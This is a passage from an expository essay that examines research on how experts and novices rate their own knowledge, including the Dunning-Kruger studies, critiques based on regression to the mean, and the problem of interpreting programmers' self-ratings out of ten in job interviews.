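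The experts were not especially modest in absolute terms either. If we divide one average by another, the typical expert in the second survey claimed to know nearly 60% of what everyone in the world collectively knows about her discipline, and the typical first-year student about a third. It is hard to believe that any one historian knows more than half of what all historians collectively know. Hansson and colleagues comment only on the students' estimates, which they think may be inflated.

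The gap between the groups is also surprisingly small. The experts rated their knowledge only 1.6 times as high as the students rated theirs, though someone with twenty years of research experience surely knows far more than that compared with a first-year student. The experts may have had a larger field in mind, as the ratio model would suggest, or the students may have guessed with little idea of what they were estimating. So learning could hold self-ratings down considerably without making experts rate themselves lower than novices.

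### What the question told the novices

The survey's instructions explained that "all there is to know" includes knowledge that nobody has yet but that people may have in the future. The argument is that beginners rate themselves highly because they don't know how much there is to know, but here the researchers reminded them before they answered. In ordinary conversation, a student who is asked "How well do you know history?" gets no such reminder, and may compare himself with the syllabus and say seven out of ten. So the survey is evidence against the strong version of the argument when people are reminded of the size of the field, but it doesn't settle whether that version holds for the plain question an interviewer would ask. Experts might also rate themselves higher on the plain question, so it isn't obvious which group the reminder affected more.

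Hansson and colleagues did not measure what anyone knew, so they can't say which group judged itself more accurately. Only about a fifth of the people they invited completed either survey. Researchers who feel they know little might be less willing to answer a questionnaire about their knowledge. If that put off more experts than students, the true gap is smaller than the one in the table. Repeating the survey doesn't solve this problem, because the team recruited both samples the same way.

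They also compared only the two ends of an academic career. A survey of first-year students and people with doctorates would miss a dip in the middle, like the one in the invented example of the ratio model, where the graduate had the lowest self-rating.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared how confident experts and nonexperts were in particular answers about climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Participants stated how sure they were after each answer. Dinerstein (2024) quotes some of the questions in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, an article for the advocacy group the American Council on Science and Health. One question was how much money a person has left if she buys $1,000 worth of stock on margin, using $500 of her own and $500 she borrows, and sells it after it loses half its value. The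 answer is nothing, because the $500 from the sale goes to the lender.

In Han and Dunning's research, experts were less overconfident than nonexperts overall, and more confident when they were right. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts, and sometimes more confident. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, says the experts may have been less overconfident because they got more answers right. Han and Dunning conclude that expertise makes people surer of what they know but "conceals awareness of what one does not know".

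That conclusion may be too strong, because experts and novices get questions wrong for different reasons. In the invented example below, two people answer 100 true-or-false questions. Each is 95% confident when she thinks she knows the answer and 50% confident when she guesses, and half of her guesses are right.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Questions she knows | 80 | 20 |
| Questions on which she holds a false belief | 10 | 10 |
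| Questions on which she guesses | 10 | 70 |
| Right answers | 85 | 55 |
| Average confidence | 90.5% | 63.5% |
| Overconfidence | 5.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Average confidence when wrong | 80% | 60% |
| Share of her 95% answers that are wrong | 11% | 33% |

The expert is less overconfident than the novice overall but more confident when she is wrong, which is the pattern Han and Dunning found. Yet both women know when they are guessing, and each holds ten false beliefs without realising they are false. The expert is more confident in her wrong answers only because she rarely guesses, so most of her mistakes come from false beliefs. The last row matters more to a listener, and there the expert does better by three to one.

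Han and Dunning also found that experts, like nonexperts, scored low on Murphy's resolution, a measure of how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To calculate it, a researcher groups the answers by stated confidence, squares the difference between the share right in each group and the share right overall, and averages the result over all the answers. If someone gives half of her answers at 60% confidence and half at 90%, and gets 50% of the first half right and 90% of the second, her resolution is 0.04. If she gets 70% of each half right, her resolution is zero, because her confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right.

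On this measure, someone who gets a share *a* of the answers right can score at most *a*(1 − *a*). The maximum is 0.24 for someone who gets 60% right and 0.09 for someone who gets 90% right, so a low score counts less against a person who is nearly always right.

Dinerstein reports that when Han and Dunning allowed for the difficulty of the questions, the experts were no longer better calibrated than the public and were more overconfident. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so on easy ones, and any given question is easier for an expert. Some of the experts' apparent good judgement may therefore have come from finding the questions easier. The invented example doesn't account for this result, which suggests that experts may be poorly prepared for questions that are hard even for them.

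Other researchers have found that knowledge improves people's sense of when they are wrong. In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (2026), people who did better on a knowledge test were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. People who did badly had fairly low confidence in all their answers, including the correct ones. However, the study compared higher and lower scorers on one test, not professionals and other people.

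Trainee doctors show signs of both underconfidence and overconfidence. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* (2026) describes a survey that asked 206 anaesthesiology residents (doctors in specialist training) 13 questions about how to determine that a patient is dead. They answered 80.9% of the questions correctly but marked only 64.2% of their answers as confident, which the researchers call underconfidence. That is debatable, since a doctor who is 75% sure may reasonably decline to mark an answer as confident. The residents were more accurate when they were confident, getting 90.8% of their confident answers right and 63.3% of the others. But half of them were confident in at least one wrong answer.

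Football referees follow the same general pattern as the experts in Han and Dunning's research. *Faster, more accurate, more confident?* (2024) found that expert referees were more confident in their yellow-card decisions than novices were, but the novices were more overconfident.

### What climate scientists and the public know about climate change

A German survey published in 2019 by the psychologist Helen Fischer and her colleagues compared experts with the public on climate change, a subject on which much false information circulates. Heidelberg University's *Trusting Our Own Knowledge* (2020) reports that about 500 people judged eight statements on the subject as true or false and rated their certainty in each answer on a six-level scale, from pure guessing to complete certainty. According to Scroll.in, an Indian news site, members of the public got 60% right on average, while 207 scientists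 working on climate change got 86% right. Guessing alone would produce about 50%, so the public's score was not far above chance.

The scientists were also more confident in their answers, and they had reason to be. The public's confidence didn't match their knowledge well. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that people often judged true statements correctly but weren't confident in their answers. The university says people were especially uncertain about false statements, whereas Eos and Scroll.in report that people were too confident that they could spot them. All three report that people judged the limits of their knowledge poorly.

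When Fischer's team gave similar statements about general science to a separate group of 588 Germans, they were much better at judging what they knew. These participants weren't experts either, so a layperson can have a fair idea of what she knows about physics and a poor idea of what she knows about climate change. Misinformation may explain the difference, but the researchers could not test that. The public's hesitant answers about climate change were often correct. Climate scientists' confident answers were usually correct too, so a listener who treated confidence as a sign of ignorance would have misjudged them.

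### Forgetting what one used to understand

The experts in these comparisons still worked in their fields. Many people count as experts because of something they studied years ago. Fisher and Keil (2016) found in *The Curse of Expertise* that such people overrate how well they can explain it. As in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments on zips, people who wrote out full explanations were surprised by the gaps in their understanding.

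The researchers separated two kinds of expertise. People acquire passive expertise through ordinary life, such as by living with cats for twenty years, and formal expertise through study, which here meant a college major. People with more education accurately judged how well they could explain everyday topics, but similar people overestimated how well they understood topics from their own major.

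Fisher and Keil trace this to forgetting. A graduate remembers that she once understood how inflation responds to interest rates, and mistakes that memory for current understanding. In the ratio model, this error inflates K, the amount she thinks she knows, and so raises her self-rating. The argument for expert modesty assumes that knowledge only grows, but someone ten years out of university may have forgotten most of the details while keeping her sense of mastery.

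A bachelor's degree is a low bar for expertise, and a working economist who explains inflation every week would probably have forgotten less than someone with only that degree. But interviewers and newspaper readers often meet people with real credentials but outdated knowledge.

### How confidence changes as people learn

The first three steps of the argument describe how one person's confidence changes, which comparing experts with novices can't show. Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, followed people as they learned something new. In four of their six studies, participants diagnosed invented illnesses, such as "zombie diseases", from physical symptoms. Each symptom was an imperfect sign, so participants had to learn from case after case how much weight to give it.

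Participants were not overconfident at the start, but after a few cases their confidence far exceeded their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning attributed this "beginner's bubble" to error-filled theories that participants formed too eagerly from a handful of cases. Later cases challenged those theories, and for a while confidence stopped growing while accuracy kept improving slowly, before confidence began to rise again.

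Complete beginners were humble, so a confident self-rating was more typical of people who had learned a little than of people who had learned nothing. During the pause, confidence levelled off. For experts to rate themselves lower than beginners, confidence would have had to fall below its starting level.

The remaining two studies found a similar pattern in surveys of financial literacy. Self-ratings rose steeply among young adults, levelled off among older ones and rose again late in life, while actual financial knowledge grew slowly and steadily with age. These surveys compared younger people with older ones, so part of the pattern could reflect differences between generations.

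The first-year students in the Swedish survey had studied for about a year, so they may have been in the bubble. If so, their self-ratings were already inflated, and the experts still rated themselves higher.

Very little exposure is enough to raise confidence. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* (2022), people became more confident that they could land a plane safely after watching a three-minute video of a pilot doing it. A semester-long introductory finance course seems to have a similar effect on students who finish it and then claim to know invented financial terms.

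Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, tried to produce the bubble by giving students a controlled amount of knowledge. They had 86 undergraduates diagnose hypothetical patients whose symptoms appeared in three stages. After each stage, the students chose one of four illnesses and rated their confidence from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. One group had no preparation, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third kept the sheet throughout. The students who had studied for five minutes were the least accurate and most overconfident of the three groups, according to The Learning Scientists' *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence*.

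The third group is a poor stand-in for experts, though, because its members could look up the answers and didn't need to learn anything. The experiment supports the claim that a little study can make people overconfident, but it doesn't test whether a great deal of study makes them humble again.

### The peak at intermediate knowledge

Surveys of the public's scientific knowledge are large enough to include everyone from people who know almost nothing to people who know a great deal. *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá, 2020) used 84,469 interviews from 34 countries that the Eurobarometer surveys collected between 1989 and 2005. Interviewees judged 13 scientific statements as true or false, or answered "don't know".

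The researchers had no direct measure of confidence, so they relied on "don't know" answers. Someone who judged her own knowledge perfectly would either answer correctly or say "don't know", so a wrong answer meant that she had thought she knew something she didn't. By this measure, people who knew very little came close to perfect judgment, because they mostly said "don't know". Wrong answers were most common among people with intermediate knowledge.

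Let *k* be the share of questions a person gets right and *c* her confidence, which is roughly the share of questions she is willing to answer. The researchers' fitted curve is approximately

c = −k² + 2k + 0.1

By this formula, someone who gets a tenth of the questions right tries to answer about 29% of them and gets about 19% of all the questions wrong. Someone who gets half right tries to answer about 85% and gets about 35% of all the questions wrong. The coefficients are rounded, and near the top of the range the formula gives impossible values above 100%, so it is only a guide to the curve's shape. Confidence, *c*, keeps rising with knowledge, *k*, though more and more slowly, so the people who know most are also the most confident. Overconfidence, the gap between *c* and *k*, peaks in the middle of the range.

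The published version of the research covers four large surveys from Europe and the United States over 30 years and finds the same peak, according to *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a press release from LIP, the Portuguese research institute where Gonçalves-Sá works. People with intermediate knowledge and high confidence also had the least positive attitudes towards science. Gonçalves-Sá told Nautilus in *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) that men were more likely than women never to answer "don't know".

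A willingness to guess could produce some of the peak by itself. If two people know nothing about any of the 13 statements, one might answer "don't know" every time and get none right and none wrong, while the other guesses every time and gets six or seven right. The researchers would place the first person at the bottom of the scale and the second in the middle, with intermediate knowledge and a great deal of overconfidence. Because the questions had only two possible answers, guessers would tend to gather in the middle of the scale and raise the number of wrong answers there.

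Direct ratings of confidence don't have this problem in the same form. The researchers ran a new survey with two such measures and again found that confidence increased faster than knowledge. They caution that their measure based on "don't know" answers might not work for subjects outside science or for tests that penalise wrong answers heavily. They also caution that the surveys don't show causation.

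## Why top performers underrate their rank

In the studies that gave the Dunning-Kruger effect its name, the best performers ranked themselves too low, mainly because they misjudged their classmates. People often cite those low rankings as proof that skill makes people modest. The Swedish results seem to conflict with this, since the experts rated their knowledge higher than students rated theirs.

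### What Kruger and Dunning measured

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell undergraduates and asked them to guess their percentile rank among their fellow students. A student at the 80th percentile has outscored 80% of the group.

In the first test, on humour, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were. The researchers scored the students by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The quarter who matched the comedians least were at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. The quarter who matched the comedians best placed themselves too low.

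Because humour is partly a matter of taste, the other tests used questions with right answers. The logic questions came from a guide to the law school admission test, and the grammar questions from a guide to a teachers' exam. In the card puzzles, students got four cards and a rule about what was on their two sides, and had to say which cards they would need to turn over to check the rule.

| Test | Quarter of the class | Real rank | Guessed rank | Real score | Guessed score |
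|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (45 students, 20 questions) | Bottom | 12th | 62nd | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| | Top | 86th | 68th | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar (84 students, 20 questions) | Bottom | 10th | 61st | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| | Top | 89th | 70th | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Card puzzles (140 students, 10 questions) | Bottom | 13th | 53rd | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| | Top | 90th | 79th | 10 | just under 9 |

On these three tests, the bottom quarter placed themselves 40 to 51 points too high, and the top quarter placed themselves 11 to 19 points too low. But the top quarter gave themselves a higher rank than the bottom quarter did on every test, so the results don't support the strong version of the argument, that experts rate themselves lower than beginners do.

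Many popular drawings of the Dunning-Kruger effect show beginners as far more confident than experts. In the talk published as Dunning and Patton (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, Dunning said he would be amazed if anyone searching for images of the effect found one like his own graph among the first twenty.

The logic scores come closest to a reversal, with the bottom quarter guessing 14.2 and the top quarter 14.0. That difference is tiny, and the groups had only 11 and 13 members. Scientific American calls these guesses "not terrible self-assessment by either group", since both were within about five questions of the actual scores.

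On the grammar test, the top quarter guessed their scores almost exactly but put their rank 19 percentile points too low. Since they judged their own scores accurately, they must have overestimated everyone else's.

### An error about other people

Kruger and Dunning explain the top group's mistake by false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people know or believe what we do. A student who finds the grammar questions easy assumes her classmates did too, so she thinks her score of 16 out of 20 is fairly ordinary, when the class averaged 13.3. In *Dunning Kruger Effect*, a later review of the research, Dunning writes that top performers "get themselves right" but misjudge other people.

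To test this, the researchers invited the top and bottom quarters back four to six weeks after the grammar test. Each student graded five classmates' tests by estimating how many answers were right. The five tests had the same average and spread of scores as the whole class, and the researchers told the students this. The students then looked at their own tests again and estimated their rank and score again.

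The top quarter were better graders. The grades they gave correlated with the real scores at 0.66, against 0.37 for the bottom quarter. After grading, they raised their estimates of their rank but not of their score. That fits false consensus, because a student who learns that her classmates did badly has no new information about how many questions she got right herself. The bottom quarter didn't lower their estimates, even though they had seen better answers than their own.

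No group re-estimated their ranks without grading, so the top students might have raised their estimates anyway. The card puzzles make this unlikely, because top scorers who re-estimated their ranks after ten minutes on an unrelated task did not change them. It is harder to rule out that the top students had assumed nothing about their classmates and guessed cautiously because they knew little about them. Grading five tests would have corrected that too. Whether they had made a wrong assumption or guessed cautiously, they lacked information about other people.

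University students may have little information about how they rank among their classmates. Collins, in *Grade inflation and the Dunning-Kruger effect*, describes an argument by the economists Marian Krajc and Andreas Ortmann. Cornell had already turned away weaker applicants, and more and more of the students it admitted received top grades, so grades distinguished less and less between them. A student who gets an A along with much of her class can't tell from that grade whether she is the best in it or merely good.

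This differs from being aware that a field is vast. The grammar test had 20 questions, and every student knew that. Grading other students' tests made the top students less modest, but it gave them no reason to think there was less grammar to know.

These top performers were also undergraduates who did well on a short test, not people with decades of training. Dunning's review describes medical students estimating their grades in obstetrics and gynaecology. Those with the lowest grades overestimated theirs by two grades, while those with an A underestimated theirs only very slightly. A grade is closer to a score than to a rank, so the A students' small error fits the idea that strong performers judge their own work fairly well.

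### Ten minutes of training

After the card puzzles, Kruger and Dunning gave half of the students ten minutes of training in solving them. All the students then reviewed their own answers and estimated their results again. The trained students in the bottom quarter lowered their estimated rank from the 51st percentile to the 32nd, and their estimated number of correct answers from 5.3 to 1.0. They also lowered their estimate of their general logical ability, from the 55th percentile to the 44th, although they had just become better at logic.

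In this study, learning did lower people's self-ratings, and the researchers quote Thomas Jefferson's remark that he who knows best "best knows how little he knows". But the training worked by showing students that particular answers were wrong, so it reduced K, how much they thought they knew, without increasing F, how big they thought the field was.

The training had the opposite effect on the top quarter, who raised their estimated rank on the test from the 78th percentile to the 87th. It therefore made people's self-ratings more accurate, but it didn't make experts modest.

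### Regression toward the mean

Some critics say the pattern needs no psychological explanation. When two measurements are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, which statisticians call regression toward the mean. For example, the children of very tall parents are usually tall, but not as tall as their parents.

Suppose that each extra point of real rank adds only 0.2 points to a student's guess. If A is her real percentile and m is the average guess in the class, her expected guess is

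G = m + 0.2 × (A − 50)

The middle of the top quarter is at 87.5 and the middle of the bottom quarter at 12.5, which gives these results:

| Average guess (m) | Guess at 87.5 | Error | Guess at 12.5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60th percentile | 67.5 | 20 too low | 52.5 | 40 too high |
| 40th percentile | 47.5 | 40 too low | 32.5 | 20 too high |

The first row looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect, although the formula treats strong and weak students alike. The slope of 0.2 is realistic because, between the bottom and top quarters in Kruger and Dunning's data, students' guesses of their rank rose by about 0.08 points for each point of real rank in logic, 0.11 in grammar and 0.34 on the card puzzles.

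The first row requires both a shallow slope and a high average guess. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that regression to the mean and most people's tendency to think they are better than average were enough to explain the effect.

*Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (PsyPost, 2023), by Eric Gaze, applies this reasoning to simulated data. Gaze and colleagues gave each of 1,154 imaginary people a random test score and a random self-ranking. On average, the bottom quarter scored better than 12.5% of the group but ranked themselves around the 50th percentile, so they seemed to overrate themselves by 37.5 percentile points. Gaze concludes that very few people are truly unskilled and unaware.

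Random data don't support such a favorable conclusion, because people who ranked themselves at random would have no idea where they stood. The simulation shows that we can't tell from a graph of quarters whether the weakest students are especially bad at judging their rank or all students are bad at it. Random guesses would put the top quarter 37.5 points too low, but the real top quarter was at most 19 points off. Much of that difference arises because students' average guess was high.

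One reason the slope is shallow is luck. Some students reach the top quarter because the questions happened to suit them, and their guesses at their rank may reflect their usual standard rather than that day's score. These errors are an artefact of the test. Another reason is that people know little about their rank, which makes their errors genuine.

There are established ways to estimate how much of a test score is luck and correct for it, though Dunning said in a recent talk that critics tend not to realise this. He reports that when he and his colleagues made this correction for a college exam, low scorers still overestimated themselves almost as much as before. He also objects that "regression" only renames the pattern, because someone still has to explain why people's guesses are so loosely related to their actual performance.

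Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) looked at people individually instead of dividing them into quarters. They reasoned that if people with low ability had especially poor insight, their self-estimates would be more scattered than other people's, and the line relating self-estimates to ability would bend. They compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with their results on a reasoning test and found neither pattern. They concluded that the effect is mostly a statistical artefact. If so, people at every level have a rather poor idea of where they stand.

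Politeness probably isn't the main reason why top performers rank themselves too low. If weak students were boasting and strong ones were being polite, paying them for accuracy would probably make their guesses more accurate. Dunning describes an experiment that offered students $30 for guessing their score on a logic test to within 5%, and $100 for guessing it exactly. Their guesses were no more accurate than those of students who were offered nothing, and nobody won the $100.

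### Whether weak performers notice fewer of their mistakes

Kruger and Dunning think weak students suffer a "dual burden". The skills needed to write a grammatical sentence are the same ones needed to recognise one, so people who lack them make mistakes and don't notice. The rival view is that everyone is about equally bad at judging their own answers.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, turned these two views into mathematical models. In both, a person estimates her score by combining what she already believed about her ability with her impression of whether each answer was right. That impression is wrong with probability ε. If ε is the same for everyone, and people expect to do fairly well, low scorers will overestimate their scores and high scorers will underestimate theirs. Neither error requires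 bad reasoning, since people with unreliable evidence should rely partly on their prior beliefs.

The dual-burden model makes ε depend on how well the person did:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions right)

To compare the models, the researchers repeated the grammar and logic studies online and analysed the answers of 3,515 and 3,543 people. The dual-burden model fitted significantly better both times. On the grammar test, the best-fitting values were ε₀ = 0.45 and α = 0.1, so someone who got every question wrong would misjudge 45% of her answers, and someone who got every question right would misjudge 35%. On the logic test, the figures were 50% and 35%.

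Weak performers seem worse at noticing mistakes, but the difference is modest. When the researchers grouped people into quarters, as Kruger and Dunning had, the two models' predictions were hard to tell apart. The researchers modelled only people's estimates of their scores, so their result doesn't explain why top performers misjudge their rank.

Later studies reached different conclusions about the dual burden. In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), Robert McIntosh and colleagues used a test of reasoning with visual patterns and reported an "empirical refutation" of it. They found that unskilled people had less information about whether their answers were right, but used what they had as well as skilled people did. Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien concluded the opposite in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2026). They asked 383 undergraduates to judge each of their answers on a 20-question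 English test, and low scorers were highly confident in both right and wrong answers.

These results may be compatible. A student who knows little grammar gets few clues that a sentence is wrong, so she will feel sure of a bad answer even if she interprets those clues sensibly. The researchers dispute whether that counts as a failure of self-knowledge or simply as not knowing grammar.

Chris Dawson and David de Meza pose a more radical challenge, described in the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*. They reanalysed data from large replications, allowing for randomness in both people's scores and their predictions of those scores, and found that the most able people were the most overconfident. They suggest that able people have the most to gain from signalling an ability that others can't see.

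Suppose a student who usually scores 15 out of 20 is lucky, scores 17, and guesses 16. Her guess is below that day's score but above her usual one. If Dawson and de Meza are right, much of the apparent modesty of high scorers could be due to this kind of luck. Their result is hard to reconcile with Dunning's, since his correction for luck changed little. But Dawson and de Meza's result concerns predicted scores, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding that top students think too well of their classmates.

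The effect may also depend on the subject. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who know little about politics generally admit it. *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (Statistical Modeling, 2021) objects to asking whether such effects are "real", because they are sometimes large, sometimes small, and sometimes run the other way.

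### When a task feels hard

Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman (2006) reversed the effect by giving people harder tasks. In their three studies, which mostly used trivia questions, people ranked themselves high on tasks that seemed easy, and low scorers made the largest errors. On tasks that seemed hard, everyone ranked themselves lower, so low scorers were nearly right and high scorers ranked themselves much too low, as in the second row of the regression table.

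One explanation is that people judge their rank partly by how hard the task felt, and don't allow enough for other people finding it hard too. False consensus can't fully explain why a top scorer would place herself at the 47.5th percentile. If she assumed that everyone had done about as well as she had, she would place herself near the 50th. To rank herself lower, she must believe that more than half did better.

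Dunning objects that people often know when they don't know the answer to a trivia question, so trivia may not create the false confidence that other tasks do. He also argues that if people's only mistake were in converting a score into a rank, low scorers would estimate their scores correctly, which they don't. Neither objection does much to weaken the theory for top scorers, because Dunning himself says they get their scores about right and their ranks wrong.

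The online studies by Jansen and colleagues offer some support. People rated the grammar test 5.6 out of 10 for difficulty and guessed, on average, that they were at the 58th percentile. They rated the logic test harder, at 6.8, and their average guess was the 52nd percentile. The two tests differed in subject as well as difficulty, so this evidence is only suggestive.

A field that feels hard could therefore lower everyone's estimate of their own rank. Researchers spend much of their time stuck on problems, and they see their colleagues' published successes more often than their colleagues' failures. If that lowers the average guess to the 40th percentile, even a researcher at the 87.5th percentile will think she is at the 47.5th. She would be just as modest in a small field if it was hard enough, so her modesty need not reflect an awareness of how much there is to know.

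This could even lead a weak student to rate himself above an excellent researcher, as the argument for expert modesty requires. Suppose a class of students finds its exercises easy, so their average guess is the 60th percentile. The student at the 12.5th percentile then guesses 52.5, five points above the researcher's guess. But the student is comparing himself with his classmates and the researcher with other researchers, so anyone who took the higher number as a sign of greater skill would choose the wrong person. If they rated themselves out of ten on a scale with undefined ends, their ratings wouldn't show that they had different groups in mind.

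Yet Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their own scores on hard tasks. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) saw a similar tendency when 410 people in Paris and Montreal estimated their chances of passing the harder levels of an anagram game. A scientist in a difficult field could therefore rank herself too low among her colleagues and still be too sure that her next experiment will work.

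### Impostor feelings

Top performers' modesty about their rank is different from impostor feelings, though people often confuse the two. Maguire, in *Double-Dipping in Dunning—Kruger*, says people with impostor feelings discount their achievements, feel like frauds and expect others to find them out. Kruger and Dunning's top scorers, by contrast, placed themselves well above average and raised their estimates when they saw how their classmates had done.

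Someone with impostor feelings discounts evidence of her own ability. A surgeon with excellent results might put them down to luck or easy patients. Learning that her colleagues do worse may not reassure her, because she has already explained her own results away. She could feel this way even with an accurate idea of how good her colleagues are and how much there is to know about surgery.

### Whether to adjust after reading about the effect

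Maguire worries that skilled people who have read about the Dunning-Kruger effect will correct themselves in the wrong direction. Someone at the 90th percentile might guess that she is at the 75th, then lower her guess to the 55th after reading that most people overrate themselves by 20 points. Maguire advises readers to add 15 points instead, unless they have evidence that they are particularly bad at something. Maguire reasons that anyone who worries about the effect is already well above average.

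Commenters on the essay pointed out that an interest in statistics doesn't make anyone good at unrelated things, such as being funny. One suspected that the advice overlooks people in the middle, who would become less accurate if they followed it.

A deeper problem with adding 15 points is that researchers found top scorers guess too low by starting from known scores, while a reader wondering about her own rank knows only her guess. In the class where the average guess is the 60th percentile, a typical student at the 87.5th percentile guesses 67.5, but so do many weaker students who are confident.

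Suppose the correlation between guesses and real ranks is 0.4, about what Kruger and Dunning found for humour. The slope for predicting a student's real rank from her guess is the square of the correlation divided by the earlier slope of 0.2, or 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. Students who guess 67.5 are 7.5 points above the average guess, so on average their real rank is 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 points above the middle, at the 56th percentile. A student who guesses 67.5 and has no other evidence of her rank should therefore lower her guess by about 11.5 points.

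In the class where the average guess is the 40th percentile, students who guess 47.5 also rank at the 56th on average, so they should raise their guesses by about 8 points. The right adjustment therefore depends on whether people usually rank themselves too high or too low on that task, which you can't tell just from knowing about the Dunning-Kruger effect.

A skilled person usually has better evidence of her rank than her own guess. If a fair test put her at the 90th percentile, she doesn't need to correct that result for bias in self-estimates, though she might allow a little for luck. If there is no test, she can look closely at other people's work, which helped Kruger and Dunning's top students rank themselves more accurately. It did not help the bottom students, who were poor judges of their classmates' answers, so someone who isn't sure which group she is in should ask a person of proven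 skill to compare her work with other people's.

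## What a self-rating out of ten tells an interviewer

Programmers who apply for jobs often have to rate their own skills from one to ten, for example in C++, a large and intricate programming language. Eric Lippert (2003), in *Six out of ten ain't bad*, explains why neither a six nor a nine means much on its own, even though the argument for expert modesty implies that an interviewer should prefer candidates who say six.

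Lippert interviewed C++ programmers while working on Microsoft's Visual Studio, a set of programming tools. He points out that asking for a self-rating out of ten doesn't define one or ten, or say whether the steps between them are equal. Ten might mean "better than 90% of programmers" or "five standard deviations above the average". One programmer in ten meets the first definition, and if skill follows a bell curve, about one in 3.5 million meets the second.

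Lippert asked the question anyway, as a trick. His team had to solve hard problems without enough information, and he wanted to see how candidates would handle one. Good candidates asked what the scale meant. Bad ones called themselves a nine without saying whether they were comparing themselves with their classmates or with Stanley Lippman, whom Lippert considers a ten. Lippert gives himself a six compared with Lippman. He used coding problems to find out how well candidates could program.

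In a comment in Microsoft's archive of the post, one reader objected that shared conventions fill in most of what the question leaves out. For example, most people understand that the step from eight to ten is much bigger than the step from two to four. Someone who answers at once may be relying on those conventions, or may just be nervous.

### What programmers mean by ten

Conventions for self-rating don't seem to help much. In 2009 oskarmellow, in *What's your C++ skill level*, asked an online group of C++ programmers to rate themselves, and two contributors proposed detailed scales of their own.

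| Rating | Scale based on achievements | Scale based on knowledge of the language |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Keeps to a narrow, safe part of C++ | Mostly uses features that C++ shares with C, an older and simpler language |
| 5 | Has tested, maintained and debugged C++ programs | Knows the standard ways of storing collections of data |
| 6 | Has designed whole successful applications | Can write code that works for many types of data |
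| 8 | Has published a library that other people use | Understands advanced books and follows changes to the language |

Someone who has designed several successful applications with simple features would be a six on the first scale and perhaps a four on the second. The contributor who proposed the second scale rated himself about eight and most of the applicants his employer interviewed below four. He added that a programmer doesn't need to be an expert to be useful. An interviewer who used his scale and turned away everyone below seven would reject many people who could do the job.

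Walter Bright, who wrote a complete C++ compiler by himself, rated his own C++ coding five out of ten. (A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can run.) He compared himself to the chief mechanic for a racing car, who can build the car but leaves the driving to others. Another contributor, who had written two substantial compilers for other languages, rated himself nine or ten, saying he could write one for C++ if he had the time. Bright replied that it would take ten years. Bright was rating how well he used the language and the other man was rating whether he could build a compiler for it, so the gap between their scores is not clear evidence that Bright was more modest.

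Programmers also tell a story that Bjarne Stroustrup, who invented C++, rates himself only six or seven. Someone on a programming website recalls asking him at a presentation and hearing "six", but that is one person's memory. No such rating appears in Stroustrup's own list of confirmed remarks, *Bjarne Stroustrup Quotes*, although he says the list is incomplete. He does confirm having said "The more you know, the more you know you don't know", but we can't infer a rating from that remark about known unknowns. Even if he did say six, the number would mean little without the scale. For example, a joke questionnaire from ACCU, a programmers' association, defines ten as Bjarne Stroustrup, so he would have to rate himself ten on it.

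### Asking what was hard

In 2023 Lippert added a better follow-up question, which came from a reader. When a candidate says "I'm an eight" without defining the scale, the interviewer asks what they found difficult as a six or a seven, and the answer shows what the candidate means by the numbers.

A similar suggestion appears in an online discussion, *If you could ask a C++ programmer one question to measure their C++ skills* (2010). Its unnamed proposer says that everyone claims to be an eight, and recommends asking what a seven would struggle with. If the candidate mentions recursion, in which a piece of code calls itself, their "eight" probably isn't far above a beginner's level, because students meet recursion early. A reader suggested asking instead what a nine could do that the candidate couldn't. To answer, candidates must name their known unknowns, and a beginner will have few.

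Brandy (2010), in *Never trust a programmer who says they know C++*, uses the same idea without asking for a number. He thinks two groups say they know C++. The first is programmers who already know C, pick up C++ quickly and feel proficient. They then go through a "valley of frustration" as they discover how complex it is, and the second group is those who have come out the other side and feel proficient again. To tell the groups apart, he remarks that C++ is extremely large and complex. The experienced programmers respond with a long list of annoyances, while the others agree vaguely and say it is just C with a few additions.

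Brandy based the two peaks on his impressions as an interviewer, and he calls the graph fake. One programmer in another online discussion described a similar path, rating himself seven after four years, four after eight years and 6.5 after fifteen. If many people follow this path, a rating of seven could come from before or after the drop, and an interviewer would have to ask a follow-up question to find out which.

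These follow-ups work only if the interviewer knows the language well enough to judge the answer. In the 2010 discussion, an interviewer described a short loop that he had often shown to candidates, believing that it ran forever. Other programmers told him that the rules of C++ don't define what that code does, so his "correct" answer was wrong. Testing a single fact can mislead even an interviewer who knows the language well. One comment on Lippert's post proposed asking candidates to define "Koenig lookup", a rule for deciding which function a piece of code refers to. Someone who had written a specification of similar rules for another language replied that they had never heard the name.

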